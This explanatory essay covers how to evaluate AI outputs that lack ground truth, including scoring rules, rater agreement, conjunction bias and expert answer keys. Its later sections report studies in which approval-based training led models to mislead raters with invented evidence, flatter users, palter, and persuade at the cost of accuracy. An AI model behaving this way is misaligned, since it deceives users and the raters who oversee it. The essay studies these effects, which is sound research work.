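# Evaluating AI Outputs When No One Knows the Right Answer

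## What does it mean that no one holds the ground truth?

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by giving it questions whose answers they already have and counting how many it gets right. The correct answer used to score an output is called the ground truth. AI systems now also produce outputs for which nobody has the ground truth. They fill gaps in ancient texts, put probabilities on events decades away and propose explanations that no laboratory has tested. People still have to decide how far to trust these outputs, and they mostly do so by asking experts or other AI systems for their opinions.

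In a building inscription from Roman Cyprus, the phrase after "they erected it" is lost except for its first letter. The modern editor completed it as "from their own means". *Apollo Restore* (McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model for filling gaps in ancient Greek texts, which ranked "in year" first and the editor's reading second. A specialist marked "in year" as plausible. The stone originally carried one specific phrase, but nobody alive has seen it.

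Or suppose an AI forecaster puts the chance of a permanently crewed base on Mars in 2060 at 15%. Human forecasters already publish numbers of this kind. The public forecasting site Metaculus has a question titled *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence*, which also requires that no major global conflict occur before then. By October 2024, 89 forecasters had answered it. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so some must have gone far above the median. No one knows yet whose answer was closer.

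The third example comes from biology. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude found an enzyme system next to a long run of repeated DNA, a layout that resembles the bacterial system behind gene editing. The enzyme is of a type that copies RNA into DNA, and laboratory tests showed that the cell makes short RNAs from the repeats. An obvious proposal is that the enzyme works on those RNAs, but *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the team had not yet shown this, or even that the enzyme is active.

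### How the truth goes missing

The answer to the Mars forecast will come too late. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard for judging a forecaster, which is to collect predictions on open questions, wait until they resolve, then score the predictions. Nobody choosing between policies today can wait until 2060. Past frequencies often give little help either. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) points out that many of the most important questions, such as how likely someone is to use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years, have no well-defined series of past data.

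The inscription once had a right answer, but the evidence for it is gone and no witnesses are left to question. For an ancient text, the nearest thing to an answer key is usually a modern editor's conjecture, which McGovern and colleagues call a "silver label" to distinguish it from ground truth. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, had the same problem with an earlier restoration model, so they tested it on undamaged text that they had hidden from it.

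The missing ground truth can also be a date. Historians have long argued over when the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, was written. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) reports that the company's model for Latin inscriptions dated the text with a smaller peak of probability around 10–1 BCE and a larger one between 10 and 20 CE. The peaks match the two main scholarly hypotheses. The result reflects the debate well, but because the debate is still open, no one can use it to determine whether the larger peak is in the right place.

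In speculative science, the evidence could exist, but nobody has produced it. The experiment may cost too much or need an instrument that no one has built. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), which introduces a test of how well AI agents infer mechanisms from data, notes that real datasets rarely pin down a single, fully specified mechanism. Several explanations can fit everything observed so far and differ only in what they predict for future experiments. Sometimes the request itself rules out an answer key. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), for example, researchers asked AI for "untested" ideas that had not appeared in the literature.

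Finally, some truths can never be observed. If a government raises the retirement age, no one can observe what employment would have been ten years later had it not. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of ways to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them, gives this kind of question as a standard case, since policy-makers are unlikely ever to get evidence on the consequences of the decision they did not take. Randomised trials get around the problem when there are many similar people or villages to assign to each option, but a single country can't both raise the retirement age and leave it unchanged in the same decade.

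These differences affect whether an answer can ever be scored. Someone will eventually be able to score the 2060 forecast, and a laboratory with enough money may be able to score the enzyme hypothesis. Scoring the inscription would take luck, such as a second copy turning up, and the unchosen policy can never be scored. An answer that seems lost can also become checkable. Vesuvius carbonised a philosophical papyrus at Herculaneum in 79 CE, and for centuries anyone would have counted its text as destroyed, but in 2026 researchers unrolled it virtually and read much of it, though gaps remain. One question can also combine two problems. Estimating how much a tax passed this year will lower emissions in 2060 requires both a long-range forecast and a comparison with a world without the tax, which nobody will observe.

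### Unknown answers and their lookalikes

Other people can judge much of what a layperson cannot. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, observes that most people can tell when a first grader's mathematics is wrong, but few can do so for a PhD-level solution. The PhD-level solution still has a ground truth, and a person with the right training can establish it. Similarly, a summary of a long book may read well and be wrong, but someone can check it by reading the book. The obstacle in these cases is the effort of checking or a shortage of qualified people, and better raters (people or AI systems that score outputs) remove it. Better raters would not help with the Cyprus inscription, because even the best epigrapher in the world has not seen the missing letters.

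Questions of value raise a different difficulty because they may have no correct answer. Informed people disagree about whether a museum should return an inscription to the country it came from, and they might still disagree if they knew every fact about the object and its history. Moral realists hold that such a question has a correct answer and that a person can be mistaken about it. Their opponents deny this, or hold that the answer depends on the standpoint of whoever asks. When raters judge answers about what the inscription said, they approve wrong ones at some rate, even if nobody can work it out, because there was a phrase on the stone. If a question of value has no correct answer, it makes no sense to ask for that rate.

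A single sentence often contains both kinds of question. "Was closing the schools worth it?" is partly a factual question about how many people would have died had they stayed open, which has an answer that nobody can observe. It is also a question about how to weigh those deaths against lost schooling, and there may be no fact that settles it. A rater who gives the whole reply a single score mixes the two. Requests for creative work cause a milder version of this confusion. As Huyen notes, it is hard to define what "good" means for an essay, and an open-ended request has no answer key because it can have more acceptable responses than anyone could list.

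Some outputs are hard to produce but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes some patience, but confirming that 89 × 97 gives 8,633 takes a few seconds. Computer code is often like this. Huyen uses the term functional correctness for judging a system by whether its output does the job. For example, a program meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers is wrong if it does not return 5 for 15 and 20. Similarly, when a mathematical proof is written in a language that a computer can verify, a program can check each step, even if the proof took years to find and no human has followed all of it. These checks don't rely on anyone's opinion about whether the output looks right, but a few test cases can miss a fault, and a verified proof establishes only the statement that someone wrote down, which may not be the one they had in mind.

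### What a rating can show

When no such check exists, evaluators rely on ratings. Increasingly the rater is an AI judge, a language model asked to score another model's outputs or its own. Huyen writes that AI judges are fast and fairly cheap, can score almost any quality a person can name, and work even without correct answers to compare against. That last feature is convenient but also risky, because a judge will score an answer about the Cyprus inscription as readily as one about the greatest common divisor, and the score doesn't show which answer could be checked.

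Two properties of ratings need separate names. Reliability is how far ratings repeat across raters, across occasions or across versions of a model. It is fairly easy to measure, because it needs only more ratings. Researchers often report it as kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

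Validity is how far a rating measures what it is meant to measure. If a panel scored restorations purely by length, with longer ones scoring higher, its members would agree perfectly, but their scores would have nothing to do with what the mason carved. Huyen notes that a consistent AI judge may likewise make the same mistakes consistently. Validity still depends on reliability, because scores that vary at random cannot follow the truth closely. In classical test theory, the correlation between a rating and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the rating's reliability, measured as the correlation between two equivalent sets of ratings. With a reliability of 0.64, that correlation can be at most 0.8, and it may be much lower.

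The direct way to measure validity is to compare ratings with the ground truth, which is missing here. McGovern and colleagues asked papyrologists and other specialists to compare restorations of real gaps, and on documentary papyri the experts' choices had a kappa of 0.67. The paper lists among its limitations that the study "evaluates plausibility rather than ground-truth correctness". The kappa therefore measures how far specialists agree on which restorations are plausible. Establishing validity, meaning whether their judgments pick out the lost words, requires other evidence, such as tests on text whose original wording survives.

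Ratings matter for a further reason: developers use them to build the systems in the first place. In training on human approval, which the field calls reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a number r. In the usual form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

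1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so that equal numbers mean even odds and a lead of 2 means that A wins about 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the original model until its answers earn higher values of r, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some developers have an AI judge make the choices instead of a person.

The raters' knowledge is the only source of ground truth in this procedure. If they can recognise a correct answer and care about correctness, rewarding what they approve of also tends to reward correct answers. If they cannot recognise one, training still pushes the model toward whatever they liked, and the reward model cannot distinguish a true answer from an appealing one.

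### Scoring probabilities

Forecasts need their own tools because a probability is rarely right or wrong the way a date is. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast may still have been good. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022) explains that, over a long period, it should rain on about 20% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 20% chance. Checking this takes many resolved questions, so one forecast about 2060 cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated by itself.

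Calibration is also possible without much knowledge. In a place where it rains on one day in five, someone who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. The Brier score penalizes such uninformative forecasts. It averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome over all questions, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

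If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't, the squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The Brier score is their average, 0.065. Someone who answered 50% to both questions would score 0.25, and someone certain and wrong both times would score 1, the worst possible. Where it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who says 20% every day would score 0.16 in the long run, while one who named the wet days in advance with certainty would score 0.

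The Brier score belongs to a family called proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the forecaster's belief and q the report. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)²; otherwise it is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

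The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p in either direction. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training AI forecasters, includes this warning in its instructions to them: "Both overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you."

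Squaring the gap between probability and outcome makes honesty the best strategy. If the score were the plain gap, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting honestly and 0.30 from claiming certainty, and so would do better to exaggerate. The argument also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. Lehmann notes that the result can fail for people who dislike risk.

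All of this needs an outcome to put into the formula, and someone has to define that outcome in advance. Under the question-writing instructions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), each question must state the exact conditions that decide the answer, a date, and a source. "Will AI transform medicine by 2060?" doesn't state what would count as transforming medicine, so it couldn't be scored even after 2060.

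Forecasters still have reason to be honest when the outcome might never be checked. If the chance of a check is c, the expected penalty is multiplied by c and is still lowest at q = p. In Lehmann's example of ten studies, people have reason to report honestly how likely each one is to replicate, provided there is some chance that somebody will repeat at least one of them. But the reward must reach the forecaster in every outcome. If a firm asks an employee how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for the forecast at the end of that quarter, the employee's best answer is zero, because a bankrupt firm won't pay. Forecasts of global catastrophe have the same problem.

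Barring a lucky find, c is zero for the Cyprus inscription. It is also zero for the policy that the government did not choose. When c is zero, every report earns the same reward, so the rule gives people no reason to prefer an honest number to a convenient one. Economists have therefore devised schemes that reward people by comparing their reports with one another's.

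## What do ratings of plausibility measure?

A plausibility rating is a rater's score for how likely or convincing an output seems, given without access to the ground truth. The specialist who marked "in year" as plausible for the Cyprus inscription was giving one. Many things can push such a score up or down, and it helps to picture the score as a sum:

rating = evidence of truth + fit with the rater's beliefs + coherence + detail + fluency + noise

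Evidence of truth is anything the rater has seen that would probably look different if the answer were false, such as a surviving stroke that fits one letter and rules out another. Coherence is how well the parts of an answer fit together, and fluency is how easily it reads. Noise is whatever makes the same person score the same answer differently on another day. Real judgments are messier than this. For example, a well-informed rater's beliefs partly reflect evidence seen earlier. But the arithmetic shows what happens when the rater has no evidence of truth.

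Suppose the terms vary independently from one answer to the next, and all raters respond to everything except noise in the same way. Evidence contributes 50 units of variance to the ratings, noise contributes 20, and the other four terms together contribute 30. Two raters' scores then correlate at 0.80, which is their reliability, and each rater's scores correlate with the evidence at 0.71. If evidence contributes only 2 units instead of 50, reliability falls only to 0.62, but the correlation with the evidence falls to 0.20. Raters with very little evidence still give varied scores and agree to a fair extent, because the other influences are as strong as before.

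Noise alone can make judgments much less accurate. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe a study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. The formula used only that clinician's way of weighing the test scores, but applied it identically every time.

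AI judges can be more consistent and still be influenced by irrelevant details. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns choices, scores and probabilities instead of text. They gave it a line reporting the sum of two dice, then asked it to sentence a shoplifter. The mean sentence was 6.34 months when the dice came to 2 and 6.81 months when they came to 12. The difference is small, but averaging more responses would not remove it, because the dice total shifts the sentences in a consistent direction.

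Coherence matters because it makes people feel that they know something. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and became convinced that he could predict how each would do. He remained convinced even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on the consistency of their information rather than its quality. A rater can therefore be very confident because several pieces of weak evidence repeat one another.

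### Plausibility and probability

Detail is the easiest term to separate from truth, because logic fixes what it does to probability. Every way in which A and B can both happen is also a way in which A can happen, so

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding a detail to a claim can never raise its probability, a fact known as the conjunction rule. The added detail can still make the claim more plausible.

The best-known demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman named Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists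 call this error the conjunction fallacy. In a version with eight statements about Linda, some students ranked the statements by probability and others by how well Linda fitted each one. The two groups' average ranks correlated at 0.98, so the students asked to judge probability ranked the statements almost exactly as the others ranked them by resemblance.

Professional forecasters made the same kind of error about world events. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend all diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average answers (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and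 0.47% for both events. The forecasters judged the detailed scenario more than three times as likely as one of its parts. For a similar pair of questions about American oil, the averages were 0.22% for a 30% fall in consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Raters of AI outputs usually also see only one detailed scenario, without the bare claim for comparison. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the invasion supplies a cause for a break in relations. People naturally ask how likely a break would be if Russia invaded, and their high answer raises their estimate for both events together.

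Experts made this error in their own subject too. Tversky and Kahneman gave internists case descriptions and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91% ranked the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom as more probable than the untypical symptom alone. When asked, 60 of 62 said they had read the single symptom as one among several, not as the patient's only symptom.

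Raters can reasonably prefer detail if they are judging usefulness. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be worth more than a forecast of 3% to 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. A single score for "quality" combines usefulness with the likelihood of being right, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

### Did people misunderstand the question?

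Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that most people who "fail" the Linda problem did not misjudge mathematical probability, because they were answering a different question. An experimenter who describes Linda at length seems to want people to use the description. But the description doesn't affect the logical relation between the two statements, so a cooperative listener takes "probable" in an ordinary sense, something like "plausible" or "credible".

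They tested this on 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained the word "probability" in the problem to an imagined non-native speaker of German. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. In another study, 20 students estimated how many of 200 women fitted each statement, and none broke the rule.

This defends the raters, but it is a problem for anyone who uses their ratings. If an evaluator asks how probable an answer is and the rater thinks the question is about how credible it sounds, the rater's reply may be sensible, but the evaluator will record a plausibility rating as a probability.

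But misunderstanding doesn't explain everything. The Istanbul forecasters chose from a scale of percentages from below 0.01% to 50% or more, so they probably didn't understand the question in a non-numerical sense. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* adds that the forecasters who rated the shorter statement cannot have read it as "suspension but no invasion", because they never saw the invasion mentioned. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version with money and without the word "probability". Students chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Of those playing for real payoffs, 65% bet on green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses, but its mix of colours looks more like the die.

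Later work puts limits on both positions. Hertwig and Kahneman ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated them with 1,032 people. Each participant answered one question about 100 people like Linda. The mean estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists", so asking for a count did not remove the effect when nobody saw both statements. Changing the wording to "bank tellers and are feminists", to rule out reading "and" as "or", made no real difference. But the effect did not appear for a second character, a rebellious son of artists named James, where the mean estimates were 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists. Added detail raises plausibility when it suits the story, so a researcher can't assume that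 it always will.

An AI judge may pass the famous version of this test and fail an unfamiliar one. Imperatrice and colleagues found that Jev answered the original Linda problem correctly all 500 times, but answered an adapted version with the same logic wrongly all 500 times. Its mean confidence in the wrong answers was about 95%. In 15,000 further responses to 30 problems of this type, it broke the rule 54% of the time. Jev may have done better on the original because its training data included the Linda problem, which appears in many textbooks.

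### Why agreement is not accuracy

If ratings follow coherence and detail, two raters can agree because both respond to the same features. A shared cue is a feature that several raters respond to in the same way, whether or not it correlates with truth. Suppose a panel rates 1,000 claims, 500 of them true. Half of the true claims and half of the false ones cite a precise figure, so citing one does not make a claim more or less likely to be true. Each rater follows this cue 90% of the time, accepting claims that have a figure and rejecting those that don't, and does the opposite the other 10% of the time. Raters depart from the cue independently of each other.

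Two raters agree when both follow the cue (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both depart from it (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree on 82% of the claims.

For two raters, the measure of agreement beyond chance is Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa that takes chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Here each rater accepts half of the claims. If they did so independently, both would accept 25% and both would reject 25%, so chance agreement is 50% and

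kappa = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

Correcting for chance matters because raters can reach the same 82% agreement by luck. If each rater accepted 90% of claims at random, they would agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of them, and kappa would be 0.

Researchers often describe a kappa of 0.64 as substantial agreement. Yet each rater is right on only half of the claims:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
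| True, with a figure (250) | 225 | 25 |
| True, without a figure (250) | 25 | 225 |
| False, with a figure (250) | 225 | 25 |
| False, without a figure (250) | 25 | 225 |

The rater does no better than chance, accepting 250 of the 500 true claims and 250 of the 500 false ones. The false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right, is 50%.

Adding raters increases agreement without improving accuracy. A majority of five such raters follows the cue 99% of the time. Two separate panels of five would agree on about 98% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.97, but each panel would still be right on only 50% of them. Averaging removes the noise that differs between raters but not the effect of the cue they share. Without a further safeguard, rewarding raters for agreeing would reward them for using the cue.

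Agreement between raters sets wide limits on their accuracy. When two raters disagree about whether a claim is true, exactly one of them is right. In the example, they disagree on 180 claims, so they average 90 correct answers each on those claims. On the other 820, they are either both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 91%. Low agreement is more informative, because two raters who disagree on 40% of claims cannot average better than 80%.

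McGovern and colleagues found a kappa of 0.67 among papyrologists, which is close to the figure here. But the papyrologists' choices very likely draw on knowledge of the language, which the imaginary raters lack.

### When the answer key is itself a vote

Many test sets have an answer key that is really a majority vote of experts, so a system's "accuracy" is its rate of agreement with that majority. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, work out what this does to scores. If three of five doctors see a disease on a scan and two do not, they assume that another doctor with similar training has a 60% chance of siding with the majority. The expected score on a set of such scans is then

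expected accuracy = p

where p is the share of experts who back the majority answer. At p = 0.6, the chance that a competent doctor gets at least 80 out of 100 right is about 1 in 60,000. At p = 0.9 it is 99%. Someone who tosses a coin on yes-or-no questions scores about 50% in either case, so as the experts' agreement falls, the expert's score sinks towards the coin's.

They checked this on 500 chest X-rays whose key came from five radiologists, scoring three other radiologists and several AI models against it. The three radiologists averaged 95% accuracy where all five key-makers had agreed, and 63% where the vote was three to two. The scores for spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show how the models compared:

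| Radiologists agreeing on the key | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

The radiologists led the models by 26 points on the X-rays with a unanimous key, but by only 5 to 7 points on the split ones, mostly because the radiologists' scores were much lower there. A test made only of split cases would make the models look nearly as good as the radiologists. It could also rank models wrongly. In the paper's three-to-two cases, an older model, Gemini 2.5, appeared to beat Gemini 3, although Gemini 3 was better where the key was unanimous.

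Elangovan and colleagues recommend collecting several expert answers per question and reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. Switching from accuracy to kappa may not help, since earlier work found that when the answer key is uncertain, weak raters can match experts on agreement statistics too.

The recommendation works well for detecting a poor model whose errors are hidden by a vague answer key. It cannot detect an error that all the experts share, because the calculation treats the majority label as correct. In the shared-cue example, the claims that every rater agreed on would form the "high-certainty" group, and half of the answers in that group would be wrong.

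Even when an answer exists, expert labels can be poor. In Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields, with some claims of known status hidden among them. Unaided, the specialists were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims. Amazon then had an AI fact-checker challenge existing labels with evidence and a written argument, and the experts decided which case was stronger. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The fact-checker gave the specialists evidence they had previously had to find themselves, which increased the first term in the sum. This method works only when there is evidence to find, and Amazon could measure the gain only because it already knew the answers to the hidden claims.

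### When expert ratings are informative

Experts' ratings can still be useful when nobody knows the answer, because background knowledge rules out many falsehoods. An epigrapher can reject any restoration of the Cyprus text that doesn't begin with the surviving letter, couldn't fit the gap, or uses a title that nobody used until centuries later. Fit with the epigrapher's beliefs is useful evidence here because those beliefs rest on thousands of other inscriptions.

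Suppose an AI system proposes 100 restorations for 100 different gaps, and 10 are right. If specialists reject 80% of the wrong ones and only 5% of the right ones, about 18 wrong and 9 or 10 right proposals remain, so the share that is right rises from 10% to about 35%. That is a large gain for a few hours' work, but most of the approved restorations are still wrong. A second round with similar specialists would probably achieve less, because the surviving errors fit what such people know. Expert review is also less effective if the system has learned from the same editions as the experts and rarely proposes anything they could dismiss at sight. Training on human approval may make such proposals even rarer.

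How much an expert's rating adds beyond this depends on how the expert learned to judge. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* reports a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under conditions that can be specified. Kahneman, who studied errors, and Klein, who studied skilled firefighters, approached the subject from opposite sides but agreed on the conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably go with the outcome, and the person must have practiced for a long time with quick, unambiguous feedback.

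Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because sick babies show early signs and a nurse soon finds out whether a suspicion was right. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers get plenty of practice and feedback, but any reliable public sign that a share will rise should already have raised its price. Kahneman and Klein consider both individual share prices and long-range political outcomes close to unpredictable.

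People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In one story, an early twentieth-century physician seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease.

Scholars whose conjectures win praise from colleagues face a milder version of this risk. They regularly learn what other scholars find convincing, which will sharpen their sense of plausibility whether or not the conjectures are true. Reputation is a doubtful way to choose a panel for the same reason. Researchers in Klein's field often rely on peer judgments to identify experts, but they also look for evidence that those judgments reflect successful performance.

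A professional can be expert at some parts of a job and not at others. Kahneman and Klein describe auditors who are good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at detecting signs of fraud. They call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Professionals often don't notice where their skill ends, so their confidence is a poor guide to how skilled they are at a particular task.

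A papyrologist may learn within months whether they read a faint letter correctly, because someone takes a better photograph or finds a fragment that joins, but they almost never learn whether their conjecture for five missing words was right. A biologist may be able to test a hunch with an experiment next week, while a theorist may have to wait for an instrument that hasn't been built. A forecaster can build a record on next year's elections, but nobody can yet check forecasts made in 2026 about 2060. Before relying on a panel's ratings, an evaluator should therefore ask how often its members have made this kind of judgment and then found out whether they were right.

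## Do ratings reward persuasive answers over accurate ones?

A model that learns from human approval can earn better ratings by giving more accurate answers or by giving more persuasive ones. How much it gains from each depends on the raters. Suppose that answers are either true or false and either polished or plain, where a polished answer is fluent, detailed and confident. Raters approve them at these rates:

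| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | 50% |
| False | 80% | 30% |

Half of all answers are true, and half of the answers in each row are polished, so raters approve 62.5% overall (the average of the four figures). The developer then trains the model on these approvals until every answer is polished. Overall approval rises to 85%, but still only half of the answers are true. Raters now approve 80% of the false answers, up from 55%.

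These raters prefer true answers in either style, but not by much. They approve 30% of plain false answers, 50% of plain true ones, and 80% of polished false ones. If an answer is already polished, making it true raises its chance of approval by only 10 percentage points, to 90%. A model therefore still gains a little by giving the true answer when it can find it, but otherwise it can improve its ratings only by polishing.

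*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people comparing two responses were more likely to prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs. Training models to satisfy such preferences sometimes made them agree with the user at the expense of truthfulness. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

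*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on approval raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one of its benchmarks, the training also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers counted: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### An early demonstration and its flaw

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), would raise approval without raising accuracy. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

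Raters then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer against its passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Raters earned more money for correct judgments.

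Wen and colleagues used training rewards that imitated human raters. For the reading task, they tried a general reward model, trained on users' choices between chatbots' answers, and a task-specific one, trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

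| | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show that its wrong answers had become more convincing. The raters did not put in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

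The raters' comments help explain the change. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because invented statistics seemed to support it. The wrong programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The model's wrong program from before training passed 58.3% on the same problem, but raters caught it more easily.

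Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of imitated approval. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

Later work cast doubt on how typical the result is. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage, and in about 86–88% of cases the shortened text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

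They then fixed the setup that used the general reward model. They switched to a newer model that could take in a whole story, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but withheld the text, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

They did not repeat the study with human raters, and they reran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found a milder version of the issue, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems that learned from user feedback. They object that the experiment provides little evidence about how strong the effect is in normal training.

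A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that many developers shorten texts in training, and that they hid the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The study is much weaker evidence about everyday chatbots than it first appeared, but its flaw makes it more relevant to questions without a known answer. Nobody can give the model or its raters the missing line of the Cyprus inscription, just as the reward model was never given the passage. In the repaired experiment, training on approval improved accuracy because the model and the reward model both had the facts.

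### Persuasion and accuracy in politics

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. They also used an AI fact-checker to assess 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

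Overall, the fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

- A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions 3.5 points further than the version from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two were thought to be the same size, so the difference probably came from OpenAI's later training.
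- For open models, the researchers built a reward model that predicted how far each possible reply would change someone's mind. Sending the most promising of at least 12 replies at each turn added 2.3 points of persuasion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.
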